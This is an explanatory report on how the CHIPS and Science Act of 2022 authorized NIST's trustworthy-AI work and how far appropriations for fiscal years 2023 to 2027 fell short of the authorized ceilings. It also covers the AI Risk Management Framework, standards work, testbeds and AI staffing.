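# The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and NIST's Work on Trustworthy AI: What Was Authorized and What Was Funded

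## What the Act told NIST to do about AI

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (Public Law 117-167), which became US federal law on 9 August 2022, is best known for its subsidies to semiconductor factories. It also contains a five-year plan for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards laboratory of the US Department of Commerce. Less than a page of that plan concerns artificial intelligence. In it, Congress told NIST to continue and expand its work on "trustworthy" AI, meaning systems with qualities such as accuracy, security and the absence of harmful bias.

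Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. It employs about 3,000 people and hosts some 3,500 guest researchers and associates, according to the Congressional Research Service overview *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (Sargent, 2022). NIST develops measurement methods, such as ways to calibrate an instrument, characterise a new material or test a product, so that two laboratories get the same answer. For AI, it develops ways to measure whether a system is accurate, secure or biased, and writes voluntary guidance for companies.

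### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally funds an agency like NIST in two steps, each through a different kind of law. An authorization gives the agency legal authority to do something and may also name a sum that Congress can later provide for it. An appropriation provides the money. As Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, an authorization alone does not let an agency spend anything.

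A sum that is "authorized to be appropriated" is a ceiling, and at most a recommendation from the committee that wrote it. Under House and Senate rules, members can object to an appropriation above the ceiling. Congress can provide less, or nothing, and Saturno notes that this holds even where a law authorizes "not less than" a certain amount.

NIST had been through this before. In 2007 Congress authorized sums that would have doubled the budgets of NIST's laboratories and construction programme in seven years, and in 2010 it stretched the schedule to eleven. Doubling in seven years takes growth of about 10 per cent a year, and doubling in eleven takes about 6.5 per cent. The actual appropriations grew by 3.6 per cent a year between fiscal years 2006 and 2016, by Sargent's figures. (A fiscal year, or FY, runs from 1 October to 30 September and takes the name of the year in which it ends.)

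If Congress orders an agency to do something but provides too little money, the order remains law, even though the agency may be unable to carry it out. The agency cannot simply make up the difference with money that Congress provided for another purpose.

### One law, two halves

The CHIPS and Science Act contains both authorizations and appropriations. Division A appropriated about $50 billion for FY2022 to FY2026: $39 billion to encourage companies to build and equip chip factories, and $11 billion for semiconductor research programmes. NIST runs these programmes for the Commerce Department, but the money was for chips rather than NIST's wider scientific work. Even the portion closest to NIST's laboratories, part of a $500 million allocation for FY2022, was for microelectronics research.

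Title II of Division B, "National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future", covers NIST's science budget. In the official text, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117-167* (2023), a compilation that includes later amendments, the title opens with funding ceilings for each year from FY2023 to FY2027, starting at about $1.55 billion for the whole agency. The title itself appropriates no money. After the ceilings, it lists many research duties, on subjects as varied as engineering biology, greenhouse gases and household plumbing.

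Title II began as a separate bipartisan bill, H.R. 4609. Haley Stevens and Michael Waltz, the chair and senior minority member of the House research and technology subcommittee, introduced it on 21 July 2021 with Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, who held the same positions on the full science committee. The committee amended the bill six days later and published its report in February 2022. That report, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future Act of 2021* (2022), argued that Congress had given NIST many new responsibilities since the last full reauthorization in 2010, while its funding had "only grown modestly". Roughly 60 per cent of NIST's facilities were in poor to critical condition.

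Much of the bill remained in the final law. The authorization ceilings for NIST's laboratories for FY2023 to FY2026 are identical, and the wording of the five AI tasks is almost unchanged.

### Section 10232, clause by clause

The AI provision, section 10232, has two subsections. Under subsection (a), NIST's director "shall continue to support" the development of AI and data science, and shall "carry out the activities" of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the 2020 AI Act). The subsection then lists five tasks as ways of doing this.

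The first of the five is to expand NIST's capabilities, "including scientific staff and research infrastructure". It is the one that most clearly depends on money. Section 10244 makes some hiring easier by letting NIST appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules, an authority that lasts five years. The House committee wanted NIST to be able to compete with private companies for talent. The 15 posts are for all of NIST's technical fields, and Congress reserved none of them for AI.

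The second task is measurement research for computer chips and other hardware designed for AI. Its subject overlaps with Division A, but the Act includes it among NIST's ordinary laboratory duties and does not entitle it to any of the $50 billion.

The third comes closest to what people usually mean by NIST's work on trustworthy AI. NIST is to support the development of technical standards and guidelines that promote "safe and trustworthy" systems. The word "support" reflects the US approach to standards, in which industry leads, mostly through voluntary standards bodies, and NIST contributes research and staff time. Congress gave eight examples of the qualities it meant: accuracy, explainability (whether people can find out why a system produced a given result), privacy, reliability, robustness (whether a system holds up under unexpected inputs), safety, security and the mitigation of harmful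 bias. H.R. 4609 did not include this list. The list begins with "such as", so NIST can work on other qualities too.

The fourth task is "creating a framework for managing risks" from AI systems. This refers to what became the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), NIST's voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing those risks. The fifth task is to produce and release cybersecurity tools, data encryption methods and guidance on good practice for both AI and data science.

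Subsection (b) says NIST may work with other agencies, companies and universities to set up testbeds, including virtual ones, to look for weaknesses that could lead to failures, malfunctions or attacks. Testbeds are controlled settings where researchers can run a system and see how it behaves. Representative Jerry McNerney proposed the idea in committee in July 2021. The version in H.R. 4609 covered only tests in virtual environments, but the final wording is broader. Congress wrote it into the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act, the permanent law that governs the agency.

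A few other sections of Title II also concern AI. Section 10224 requires NIST to research and test AI-enabled defences against cyberattacks, partly by producing data sets for training defensive systems. Section 10226 requires it to run a programme in which vendors can test biometric identification technology, including facial recognition, for accuracy and bias. Section 10230 sets up measurement research on advanced communications, which may include AI systems that operate antenna arrays or networks of connected devices.

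### "Shall" and "may"

NIST must carry out the five tasks in subsection (a), which uses the word "shall", but it can lawfully choose not to build the testbeds in subsection (b), which uses "may". Congress clearly saw a difference between the words, because in section 10241 of the same title it replaced "may" with "shall" in an older NIST provision on educational outreach. Summaries often lose the distinction. For example, NIST's web page *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* includes testbeds among the things the 2022 Act "directs" the agency to do.

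Section 10232 sets no deadline or end date for NIST's AI duties. Elsewhere in Title II, Congress gave NIST one year to publish cybersecurity resources for research universities and 30 months to produce a plan for the future of its neutron research centre.

The Act gives AI no separate sum. Each year's ceiling for laboratory work is a single figure that covers AI and every other field of NIST research. In the same part of the law, Congress did set aside $31 million of the FY2023 ceiling to establish a national supply chain database. The House committee wanted NIST to spend 50 per cent more on cybersecurity and privacy in FY2022, but its report has no similar request for AI.

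A duty worded this way is hard to breach. NIST must do something to "continue to support" AI, but the text sets no staffing level, amount of research or standard of quality by which anyone could show that it had done too little. The loose wording also gives NIST little support for a funding request when money is short. An agency with a statutory deadline can tell Congress that it will miss the date without more funds, but NIST cannot make that argument from Section 10232.

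### What the 2020 AI Act had already ordered

Much of section 10232 was already in the 2020 AI Act, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence authorization act that became law on 1 January 2021. The part about NIST is now section 278h-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. It requires NIST to advance frameworks, standards and methods for AI in general, and to support a framework for reducing the risks of deploying AI, standards for trustworthy systems, and standards for detecting bias in training data and applications. It also contains a longer list of optional activities and several assignments with deadlines. For example, NIST had one year to produce guidance on voluntary data sharing and best practices for documenting the data sets used to train AI.

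| Task | 2020 AI Act, NIST section | 2022 Act, section 10232 |
|---|---|---|
| Expand staff and research infrastructure | No provision | Duty |
| Measurement research for AI chips | Permission | Duty |
| Standards for trustworthy AI | Duty | Duty, with "safe" and eight example qualities added |
| Risk management framework | Duty, due within two years | Duty, no date |
| Cybersecurity tools and encryption methods | Permission to research the security of AI systems | Duty to develop and publish |
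| Testbeds | No provision | Permission |

The 2020 AI Act called for the risk framework, the item people most easily credit to the wrong law. Congress gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to work with other agencies and the private sector on a "voluntary risk management framework", which NIST then had to update periodically. The framework had to cover how to develop trustworthy systems, assess them and reduce their risks. It also had to establish common definitions for terms such as transparency, fairness and robustness, include case studies and align with international standards where appropriate. It could not require anyone to use a particular product.

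The 2020 AI Act already required NIST to produce the AI RMF, so NIST would have had to do so even if Congress had left section 10232 out of the CHIPS and Science Act. When the 2022 Act became law, less than five months remained of the two years the 2020 Act had given NIST. The framework can look like a product of the 2022 Act because NIST published the first version in January 2023. On its mandates page, NIST also traces the AI RMF to the 2020 Act and says the 2022 Act "reinforces" the earlier law.

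"Reinforces" is a fair word for what the 2022 Act did for the framework and the standards work. It fits the staffing task less well, because the NIST section of the 2020 AI Act doesn't mention scientists or research infrastructure. The additions in 2022 were the staffing task, permission to build testbeds, and a requirement to do chip measurement and some cybersecurity work that had been optional. These additions are modest, and most would cost money to carry out.

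The defence act of January 2021 set up programmes for AI as well as the semiconductor programmes that Division A later funded. In August 2022 Congress appropriated about $50 billion for the chip programmes and authorized NIST's AI work for a second time.

That second authorization did not extend the first. The 2020 AI Act has its own ceilings for NIST's AI work, one for each year from FY2021 to FY2025. When Congress added the testbeds in 2022, it relettered the subsection containing those ceilings from (g) to (h) but did not change the amounts or the final year. The section therefore has no figure for FY2026 or FY2027, the last two years of the Title II plan. NIST's duties still continue. An authorization of money can expire while the authority to run the programme stays in force, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* explains.

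## Authorized and appropriated money, fiscal years 2023 to 2027

Section 10211 of the CHIPS and Science Act sets a funding ceiling for NIST in each of five years and divides it among three accounts. The laboratory account, formally Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), pays for NIST's own research, including its AI work. A construction account pays for buildings and repairs. The third account funds the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of regional centres that advise smaller manufacturers, and Manufacturing USA, a group of institutes that develop production technology.

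The ceilings below, in millions of dollars, come from the compilation of the law by the U.S. Congress.

| Fiscal year | NIST total | Laboratories | Construction | Manufacturing programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,551.5 | 979.1 | 200.0 | 372.4 |
| 2024 | 1,651.6 | 1,047.6 | 200.0 | 404.0 |
| 2025 | 2,039.9 | 1,120.9 | 200.0 | 719.0 |
| 2026 | 2,158.4 | 1,199.4 | 200.0 | 759.0 |
| 2027 | 2,283.4 | 1,283.4 | 200.0 | 800.0 |

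The laboratory ceiling rises by 7.0 per cent every year after FY2023, which suggests that Congress picked a growth rate rather than adding up what NIST's new duties would cost.

The total grows less evenly. It rises by $388 million in FY2025, and $315 million of that is for manufacturing, mostly because the ceiling for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership increases from $300 million to $550 million. Over the five years, the manufacturing ceiling more than doubles, the laboratory ceiling rises by 31 per cent, and the construction ceiling stays the same.

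In FY2022, the year before the plan began, Congress gave NIST $1,230.1 million, including $850.0 million for the laboratory account. A few weeks after the Act became law, Sargent calculated that Congress would need to increase the total by 86 per cent and the laboratory account by 51 per cent to reach the FY2027 ceilings.

### Enacted amounts and earmarks

NIST's published totals make the shortfall look smaller than it was because they include earmarks, which are funds that Congress directs to named projects outside the agency. These funds pass through NIST's accounts but do not pay for NIST's own research. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the laboratory account supported 2,450 staff positions in FY2026, none of which depended on earmarked money.

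The FY2026 appropriation, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2026, provided $1,249.2 million for the laboratory account, 4 per cent more than the authorized $1,199.4 million. This was 45.7 per cent more than the account received in FY2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). But $405.3 million was for earmarks, which left $843.9 million for the laboratories, about 30 per cent below the authorized amount and $13 million less than the year before.

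For the construction account, Congress similarly provided $385.9 million, nearly twice the ceiling, but $257.9 million of that was for outside projects. The remaining $128.0 million was still well above the $87.8 million NIST had for its buildings in FY2025, so the FY2026 law increased funding for repairs but not for research.

The table gives the figures for three years, in millions of dollars. The FY2024 earmarks are rounded.

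| | Ceiling | Enacted | Earmarks | Without earmarks | Gap below ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, FY2024 | 1,047.6 | 1,080 | 223 | 857 | 18% |
| Laboratories, FY2025 | 1,120.9 | 857.2 | 0 | 857.2 | 24% |
| Laboratories, FY2026 | 1,199.4 | 1,249.2 | 405.3 | 843.9 | 30% |
| NIST total, FY2024 | 1,651.6 | 1,460 | 303 | 1,157 | 30% |
| NIST total, FY2025 | 2,039.9 | 1,156.9 | 0 | 1,156.9 | 43% |
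| NIST total, FY2026 | 2,158.4 | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 1,183.9 | 45% |

Over these three years, the laboratories received about $810 million less than Congress had authorized. In two of those years, the amount enacted for the laboratory account was above its ceiling.

The gap for NIST as a whole is larger, mainly because of manufacturing. In FY2026 Congress provided $212 million for the two manufacturing programmes against a ceiling of $759 million, which accounts for $547 million of the $975 million gap in NIST's total. The laboratories account for $356 million and construction for the rest. The percentage for the whole agency is therefore a poor measure of the gap in research funding.

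NIST's funding was strongest relative to the plan in FY2023, when it totaled $1,694.3 million, according to a Congressional Research Service count that includes supplemental appropriations (money provided outside the regular annual bill). The total exceeded the authorized ceiling by $143 million only because it included earmarks, about $332 million of which were for outside construction projects. The laboratory account received about $953 million including earmarks, roughly 3 per cent below its ceiling.

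### The unfinished budget for FY2027

The Act's spending ceilings are highest in FY2027, the last year of the plan, but the White House requested $853.9 million for NIST, 63 per cent below the ceiling. That includes $729.1 million for the laboratories, 43 per cent below their ceiling. The request would end federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership and cut laboratory funding by $114.7 million from its FY2026 level, excluding earmarks. AI is the only laboratory programme for which the White House sought an increase.

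The House Appropriations Committee took up its bill in May 2026. The bill would give NIST $1.3 billion, $547.4 million less than in FY2026, according to the committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. It includes $725 million for the laboratories, excluding earmarked projects, according to the committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. That is $4 million less than the White House requested. But the committee rejected the plan to end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, and the bill would keep its funding at $175 million.

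Other sources give much smaller figures for the NIST cut in the same bill. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill* (2026), for example, puts NIST's funding at around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million. The difference seems to come from earmarks. The $547 million cut is measured from an FY2026 total that included $663 million in earmarks, while the $160 million figure matches the change in NIST's own programmes.

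The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November, before its members had voted on it. The bill includes $1.1 billion for NIST, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary does not give a separate laboratory figure or specify whether the total includes earmarks, so the total cannot be compared directly with the House's $725 million. With or without earmarks, $1.1 billion is less than half the authorized total.

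Neither bill is law, so NIST is operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps funding at FY2026 levels until 11 December 2026. The Senate passed it 90 to 6 on 8 August, and the House passed it 370 to 48 on 1 September (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). At the end of November another stopgap looked likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected one that would last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

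If Congress kept the laboratories' funding at the FY2026 level, excluding earmarks, for all of FY2027, they would finish the five-year plan 34 per cent below the authorized ceiling.

### Why the money fell short

In June 2023, ten months after the CHIPS and Science Act became law, the Fiscal Responsibility Act capped discretionary spending (the part of the budget that Congress sets each year) for FY2024 and FY2025. The caps let spending grow by only 1 per cent in the second year, while Section 10211 had the laboratory ceiling growing by 7 per cent. NIST's laboratory funding could have grown that fast only if Congress had given other agencies less.

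Congress then failed to pass regular bills for FY2025. Instead, a continuing resolution that President Trump signed on 15 March 2025 covered the rest of the fiscal year. It kept most accounts in NIST's appropriations bill at their FY2024 level and removed the earmarks. The laboratories' funding, excluding earmarks, therefore stayed at $857.2 million, while the authorized amount rose by $73 million.

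Between FY2024 and FY2026, the laboratories' gap grew from about $190 million to $356 million. The rising ceiling again accounts for most of that growth, $152 million, and a funding cut for only $13 million. Flat funding still buys less research over time because salaries and prices rise. NIST calculated that it would need another $14.3 million in the laboratory account just to cover inflation in FY2027.

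NIST also competes for funding with much larger agencies. The annual Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds NIST along with the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The FY2026 law divided $82.6 billion among them, with $37.1 billion for the Justice Department, $24.4 billion for NASA and $1.8 billion, including earmarks, for NIST. Congress limits the bill's total before it settles the individual accounts, and a high authorization for one agency does not raise that limit.

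The House bill for FY2027 shows this competition. Its total is $670 million lower than in FY2026, but the Justice Department would receive $1.56 billion more, including large increases for the FBI and for holding federal prisoners. NASA's funding would stay level. The committee made room for this by cutting funding elsewhere, including for NIST and the National Science Foundation, which would lose $1.75 billion. In the Senate, preparations for the 2030 census add pressure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the census as a constitutional obligation that needs substantial extra money in the last years of each decade.

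White House priorities also changed. For FY2023 President Biden requested $975.0 million for the laboratories, only $4 million below the ceiling that Congress later authorized. For FY2026 President Trump requested $707.2 million, 41 per cent below the ceiling, but Congress gave the laboratories 19 per cent more than he requested, even without earmarks. The gap between authorized and enacted funding had already reached 18 per cent in FY2024, while Biden was still president. The change of administration therefore explains the low requests for FY2026 and FY2027 better than it explains the shortfall in enacted funding.

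Earmarks hide the shortfall in the headline figures, but what happened in FY2025 gives no reason to think they caused it. Congress removed $223 million of earmarks from the laboratory account that year and gave none of the money to NIST's researchers. If the $405.3 million in earmarks in FY2026 had gone to NIST's own research, the laboratories would have had slightly more than their full authorization, but there is little sign that Congress would have spent it that way.

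### The doubling targets of 2007 and 2010

NIST's earlier doubling targets, set in the America COMPETES Act of 2007 and its 2010 reauthorization, ran into the same difficulty. They also applied to the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department's Office of Science. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama supported the doubling goal, and Sargent found that NIST's laboratory research had broad support and attracted little controversy.

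Even so, funding for NIST's laboratories and construction grew at a rate that would have doubled it in about 20 years. The authorizations expired at the end of FY2013. Sargent attributed the slow growth to tight limits on the overall federal budget. If he is right, broad support for funding NIST's research did not protect that funding when money was short.

The 2022 plan was more ambitious for NIST as a whole, with growth at a pace that would have doubled the total in about six years, but it has produced less growth. Without earmarks, the laboratory and construction accounts together grew from about $930 million in FY2022 to $972 million in FY2026, or roughly 1 per cent a year, compared with 3.6 per cent a year under the COMPETES targets. Repair money accounts for all of the increase, since the laboratories had slightly less in FY2026 than in FY2022.

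### Competitiveness and restraint

People who want Congress to appropriate the full authorized amounts argue mainly that the money helps the United States compete economically. In the early 2000s, leaders in industry, universities and government worried that federal spending on the physical sciences and engineering was growing too slowly to keep the country at the forefront of new technology. That concern led to the COMPETES targets. House Democrats made a similar case against the FY2027 bill, calling its research cuts a continuation of "attacks on America's scientific and economic competitiveness". They said companies depend on NIST's measurements and standards when developing new products.

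Their summary does not estimate the economic loss, and the effect of missing measurement research is hard to observe, but the effect inside NIST is easier to see. The laboratories' own funding fell slightly between FY2025 and FY2026, so growth in some fields required cuts in others. Funding for critical and emerging technologies (AI, quantum science and biotechnology) rose from $154.1 million to $203.4 million. Funding for core measurement work fell from $388.8 million to $332.0 million, and the number of positions in it fell from 1,308 to 1,188.

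One argument for restraint is that the budget is limited. The Senate committee said its bill balanced law enforcement, national security, economic development, research and space exploration at a time of limited resources. House Republicans said theirs "right-sizes federal agencies" and returns them to their core missions. A supporter of restraint could also argue that the authorized ceilings are a weak measure of need. If the laboratory figures were based on a growth rate rather than on costs, a 30 per cent gap does not mean that 30 per cent of a necessary programme went unfunded.

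Critics of NIST's work with manufacturers have also long questioned whether the government should pay for help that companies could buy themselves, and whether officials can choose technologies better than markets do. Trump sought to end federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership in his first term too, but Congress kept funding it. These objections concern the largest part of the gap between NIST's authorized and appropriated totals, because the Act set its steepest increases for the manufacturing programmes.

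A return to core missions is a much weaker argument for cutting the laboratories, since it would seem to favour measurement, NIST's central task since 1901. Yet apart from the removal of earmarks, the largest laboratory cut in the FY2027 request is $52.9 million from fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement.

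## How much of the money reached AI work

AI is a small part of NIST's laboratory budget, but its share has grown while the total has shrunk. NIST's FY2027 budget documents list AI as a separate line for three years. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI funding | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Obligations | 38.2 | 70.0 (planned) | 73.0 (planned) |
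| Positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time-equivalent staff | 67 | 82 | 111 |
| Share of laboratory funding, excluding earmarks | 5.9% | 6.6% | 10.0% |

One full-time equivalent is a year's work by one full-time employee, so two half-time employees count as one. All of the $16.1 million programme increase in the FY2027 request is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute.

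An obligation is a legal commitment to spend, such as a signed contract or a grant award. Obligations can fall below the year's appropriation if an agency is slow to hire or sign contracts. They can also exceed it, because NIST can carry unused laboratory money into the next year.

NIST committed only 75 per cent of its AI money in FY2025, leaving $12.8 million unused, and then planned to commit $14.0 million more than its AI appropriation in FY2026. In FY2025 it committed 97 per cent of its quantum science money and 98 per cent of its biotechnology money. The late budget that year affected all three fields, so it does not explain why AI was so far behind. The overhaul of the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 may have slowed spending. Whatever the reason, a larger AI appropriation would probably not have produced much more AI work in FY2025.

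In the explanatory statement accompanying the FY2026 appropriations act, Congress called for "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Up to $10 million of that was for CAISI. Congress also told agencies to follow the statement's directions, so NIST could not cut AI funding to protect other laboratory programmes. NIST allocated $1 million more than the minimum.

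### Earlier years and the AI ceilings

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* (2023) and *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* both group research under "Laboratory Programs" and list no separate amount for AI, so the AI budget line cannot be traced back to 2022.

Congress provided $35 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work in FY2023, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sweeping Appropriations Act of 2023 Makes Investments in AI*. By FY2026, the amount Congress set aside for AI had risen by 57 per cent, to $55 million. Over the same period, laboratory funding excluding earmarks fell by 5 per cent, from $890.5 million to $843.9 million.

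A government-wide tally of AI research gives a higher figure for FY2023, $46.8 million, as Federal Budget IQ reports. That figure is the amount requested. The tally also uses a broader definition that includes projects mainly about other subjects, such as robotics or data management, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* puts the request at $14 million above the previous year, which implies about $33 million in FY2022.

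For FY2024 the White House requested $20 million more for a group of technologies that included AI, according to NIST's *President's FY 2024 Budget Request To Congress*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the House bill included $15 million for AI standards and the risk framework, while the Senate bill directed NIST to continue that work without specifying an amount. Funding for NIST's laboratories, excluding earmarks, ultimately fell by $33 million that year.

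The AI ceilings in the 2020 AI Act, which are in the U.S. Code, are the nearest thing to a legal target for this spending. They are $64.0 million for FY2021, $70.4 million for FY2022, $77.4 million for FY2023, $85.2 million for FY2024 and $93.7 million for FY2025. They rise by about 10 per cent a year, so here too Congress seems to have chosen a growth rate.

AI funding fell further below its ceiling than laboratory funding as a whole. In FY2025 the AI line was 46 per cent below its ceiling, while laboratory funding was 24 per cent below the ceiling in the CHIPS and Science Act. In FY2023 the $35 million for AI was 55 per cent below its ceiling. The true gaps for AI may be somewhat smaller, since some of NIST's AI work is funded outside the AI line. Its cybersecurity programme, for example, studies how the spread of AI changes security and privacy risks.

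### What full funding might have meant for AI

In FY2026, the AI line was $56.0 million of the $843.9 million provided for NIST's laboratories, or 6.6 per cent. If Congress had provided the full $1,199.4 million it authorized for the laboratories, and AI had kept the same share, AI would have received about $80 million, or $24 million more than it did. In its FY2027 request, NIST puts the cost of 34 new AI positions, including contracts and equipment, at $16.1 million. At that rate, $24 million would pay for about 50 positions.

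The calculation's weak point is its assumption that AI would have kept its share. The CHIPS and Science Act did not reserve a share for AI, and the share has varied. At the FY2025 share of 5.9 per cent, the same calculation gives about $71 million.

AI's funding also has not simply followed the laboratories' total in recent budgets. Of the $49 million increase for critical and emerging technologies in FY2026, quantum science and biotechnology received $44 million and AI only $5 million. The White House then proposed favoring AI in FY2027, with an AI budget of $73 million and deep cuts to quantum science and biotechnology. That would bring AI close to the $80 million in the example, even with the laboratories' total far below its ceiling.

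$24 million is a rough estimate of the funding AI work lost, and the real figure could be much lower. Even $80 million would have been less than the 2020 AI Act authorized for FY2025.

### Staff and buildings

The first task in section 10232 is to expand staff and research infrastructure. AI staffing was due to grow from 67 full-time equivalents in FY2025 to 82 in FY2026. There is no separate AI count for earlier years, so it is impossible to tell how much AI staffing has grown since the Act became law.

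Staffing across NIST's laboratories fell by 16 per cent, from 2,650 full-time equivalents paid from the laboratory account in FY2024 to 2,218 in FY2025. Laboratory funding, excluding earmarks, was the same in both years, so a smaller appropriation cannot explain the fall. The Trump administration was reducing staff across the government at the time. For FY2026 it proposed cutting another 556 positions, some of them vacant, from NIST's laboratory programmes, while keeping AI and quantum science as priorities.

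NIST has not published how many of the people who left worked on AI. In March 2026, it asked its outside advisory committee how it could attract talented AI researchers faster, in a question at the end of a survey of its AI programmes (NIST, 2026).

NIST's buildings are a more general problem. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that decaying facilities had delayed important technology work, damaged costly equipment and made technical staff less productive. NIST called the deterioration of its nearly 70-year-old facilities "rapidly worsening". In its FY2024 request, it asked for $48.6 million more for repairs and better research space, and named AI among the programmes that would benefit.

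The White House requested $262.1 million for construction that year, and Congress provided $87.8 million for NIST's own buildings. This shortfall probably matters more to a laboratory that needs steady temperatures for delicate instruments than to a team testing software. NIST linked the repairs to AI only by including AI in a list, and there is no known case of a building problem delaying an AI product.

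### Chips and standards

Research on measuring AI chips, the second task, is the hardest to trace. Elham Tabassi, who then led NIST's trustworthy AI programme, described its work to two House subcommittees in October 2023. Her testimony, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, listed hardware for AI as a research area, and NIST scientists had recently designed new circuits for supercomputing. NIST's March 2026 survey covers evaluations, guidelines and standards but no chip research. The research may have continued, because the survey leaves out the physical science laboratories where much of it would take place.

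NIST produced more for the third task, standards for trustworthy AI. Its published guidance on identifying and managing bias groups the sources of bias as computational, human and systemic (arising from institutions and society). Two other publications cover how AI systems can explain their results. Tabassi also coordinated federal agencies' work on AI standards.

Formal standards have come more slowly. In March 2025 NIST announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts that it would give to private standards bodies to develop. It chose to cover the testing of AI systems and the documentation of models and data sets. A year later it had released outlines of both but not full drafts. According to NIST, a separate framework for evaluating AI systems, called TEVV-Athlon, was open for public comment until 6 October 2026.

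The 2020 AI Act gave NIST until January 2022 to develop best practices for documenting training data, which makes the documentation standard look especially late. The standard is a separate product from those best practices, so the outline does not prove that NIST missed the deadline. There is also no evidence that a lack of money delayed the standard. NIST cannot finish a voluntary standard alone because companies and other members of a standards body have to agree on it.

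### The risk framework

NIST completed the fourth task first. It held workshops, asked for public comments and circulated drafts, then published version 1.0 of the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, about three and a half weeks after the two-year deadline in the 2020 AI Act.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants software to pick out urgent X-rays, for example, would first decide who is responsible for the system (govern). It would then work out whom a missed case could harm (map), test how often the software misses urgent cases and for which patients (measure), and decide whether to fix, limit or reject it (manage). The hospital would repeat these steps while the software was in use.

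The framework also describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST set no pass mark for any of these characteristics. It published a playbook of suggested actions alongside the framework and opened an online resource centre in March 2023.

In June 2023, as chatbots and image generators were spreading quickly, NIST formed a public working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. About 1,000 people took part. Their work led to a generative AI profile, a version of the framework adapted to that technology. NIST published it in July 2024, according to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026).

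A new edition of the framework has taken longer. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST listed the revision as future work in March 2026, and its website still described it as in progress in August. Lack of money probably does not explain the delay, since deleting a few subjects from an existing document costs little. NIST may be making wider changes, but it has not said what they are.

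The framework remains voluntary, but the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, a House bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in March 2026, would change that for federal agencies. NIST would write standards consistent with the framework, including minimum requirements, for AI systems that agencies use, and the Secretary of Commerce could then make those standards compulsory. National security systems would be exempt.

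NIST would also have to write standards for labelling AI-generated content, recommend training for agencies that buy AI, and periodically check whether its guidance works. The bill specifies no amount of money for any of this. Only one duty, a study of gaps in the standards for testing AI that agencies buy, depends on the "availability of appropriations". If Congress passed the bill as written, NIST would have to do the rest whether or not it received more money.

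### Cybersecurity guidance and testbeds

For the fifth task, cybersecurity tools and guidance, NIST drafted a Cyber AI Profile. It adds AI-specific priorities to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains. The draft covers protecting AI systems from attack, using AI for defence, and stopping attackers who use AI. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, more than three years after the Act became law.

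In November 2026, NIST published the findings of a May workshop on responding to AI failures and attacks, which more than 400 people attended. Participants saw a need for clearer responsibilities among the companies that build AI models and those that use them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST has used for AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026.) A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. It focuses on AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text.

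Section 10232 also calls for data encryption methods. The closest result is a contest on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyse data without exposing the people in it. NIST ran the contest with other US agencies and the British government, and the prizes totalled $1.6 million. The two governments had announced the contest in December 2021, so the 2022 Act did not create it.

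Testbeds are optional under the Act, but NIST has built several. One, Dioptra, lets users attack an AI model in a controlled setting and measure how much its performance drops. Users can swap in different models, data, attacks and defences. NIST released it as free software on 26 July 2024.

NIST also runs evaluations with outside teams. In NIST GenAI, some teams build systems that generate content and others try to tell it apart from human work. NIST published results from a text pilot in June 2025 and scheduled new text and image-watermarking challenges for October 2026. In another programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), NIST examines how accurate a system is and what happens when people use it.

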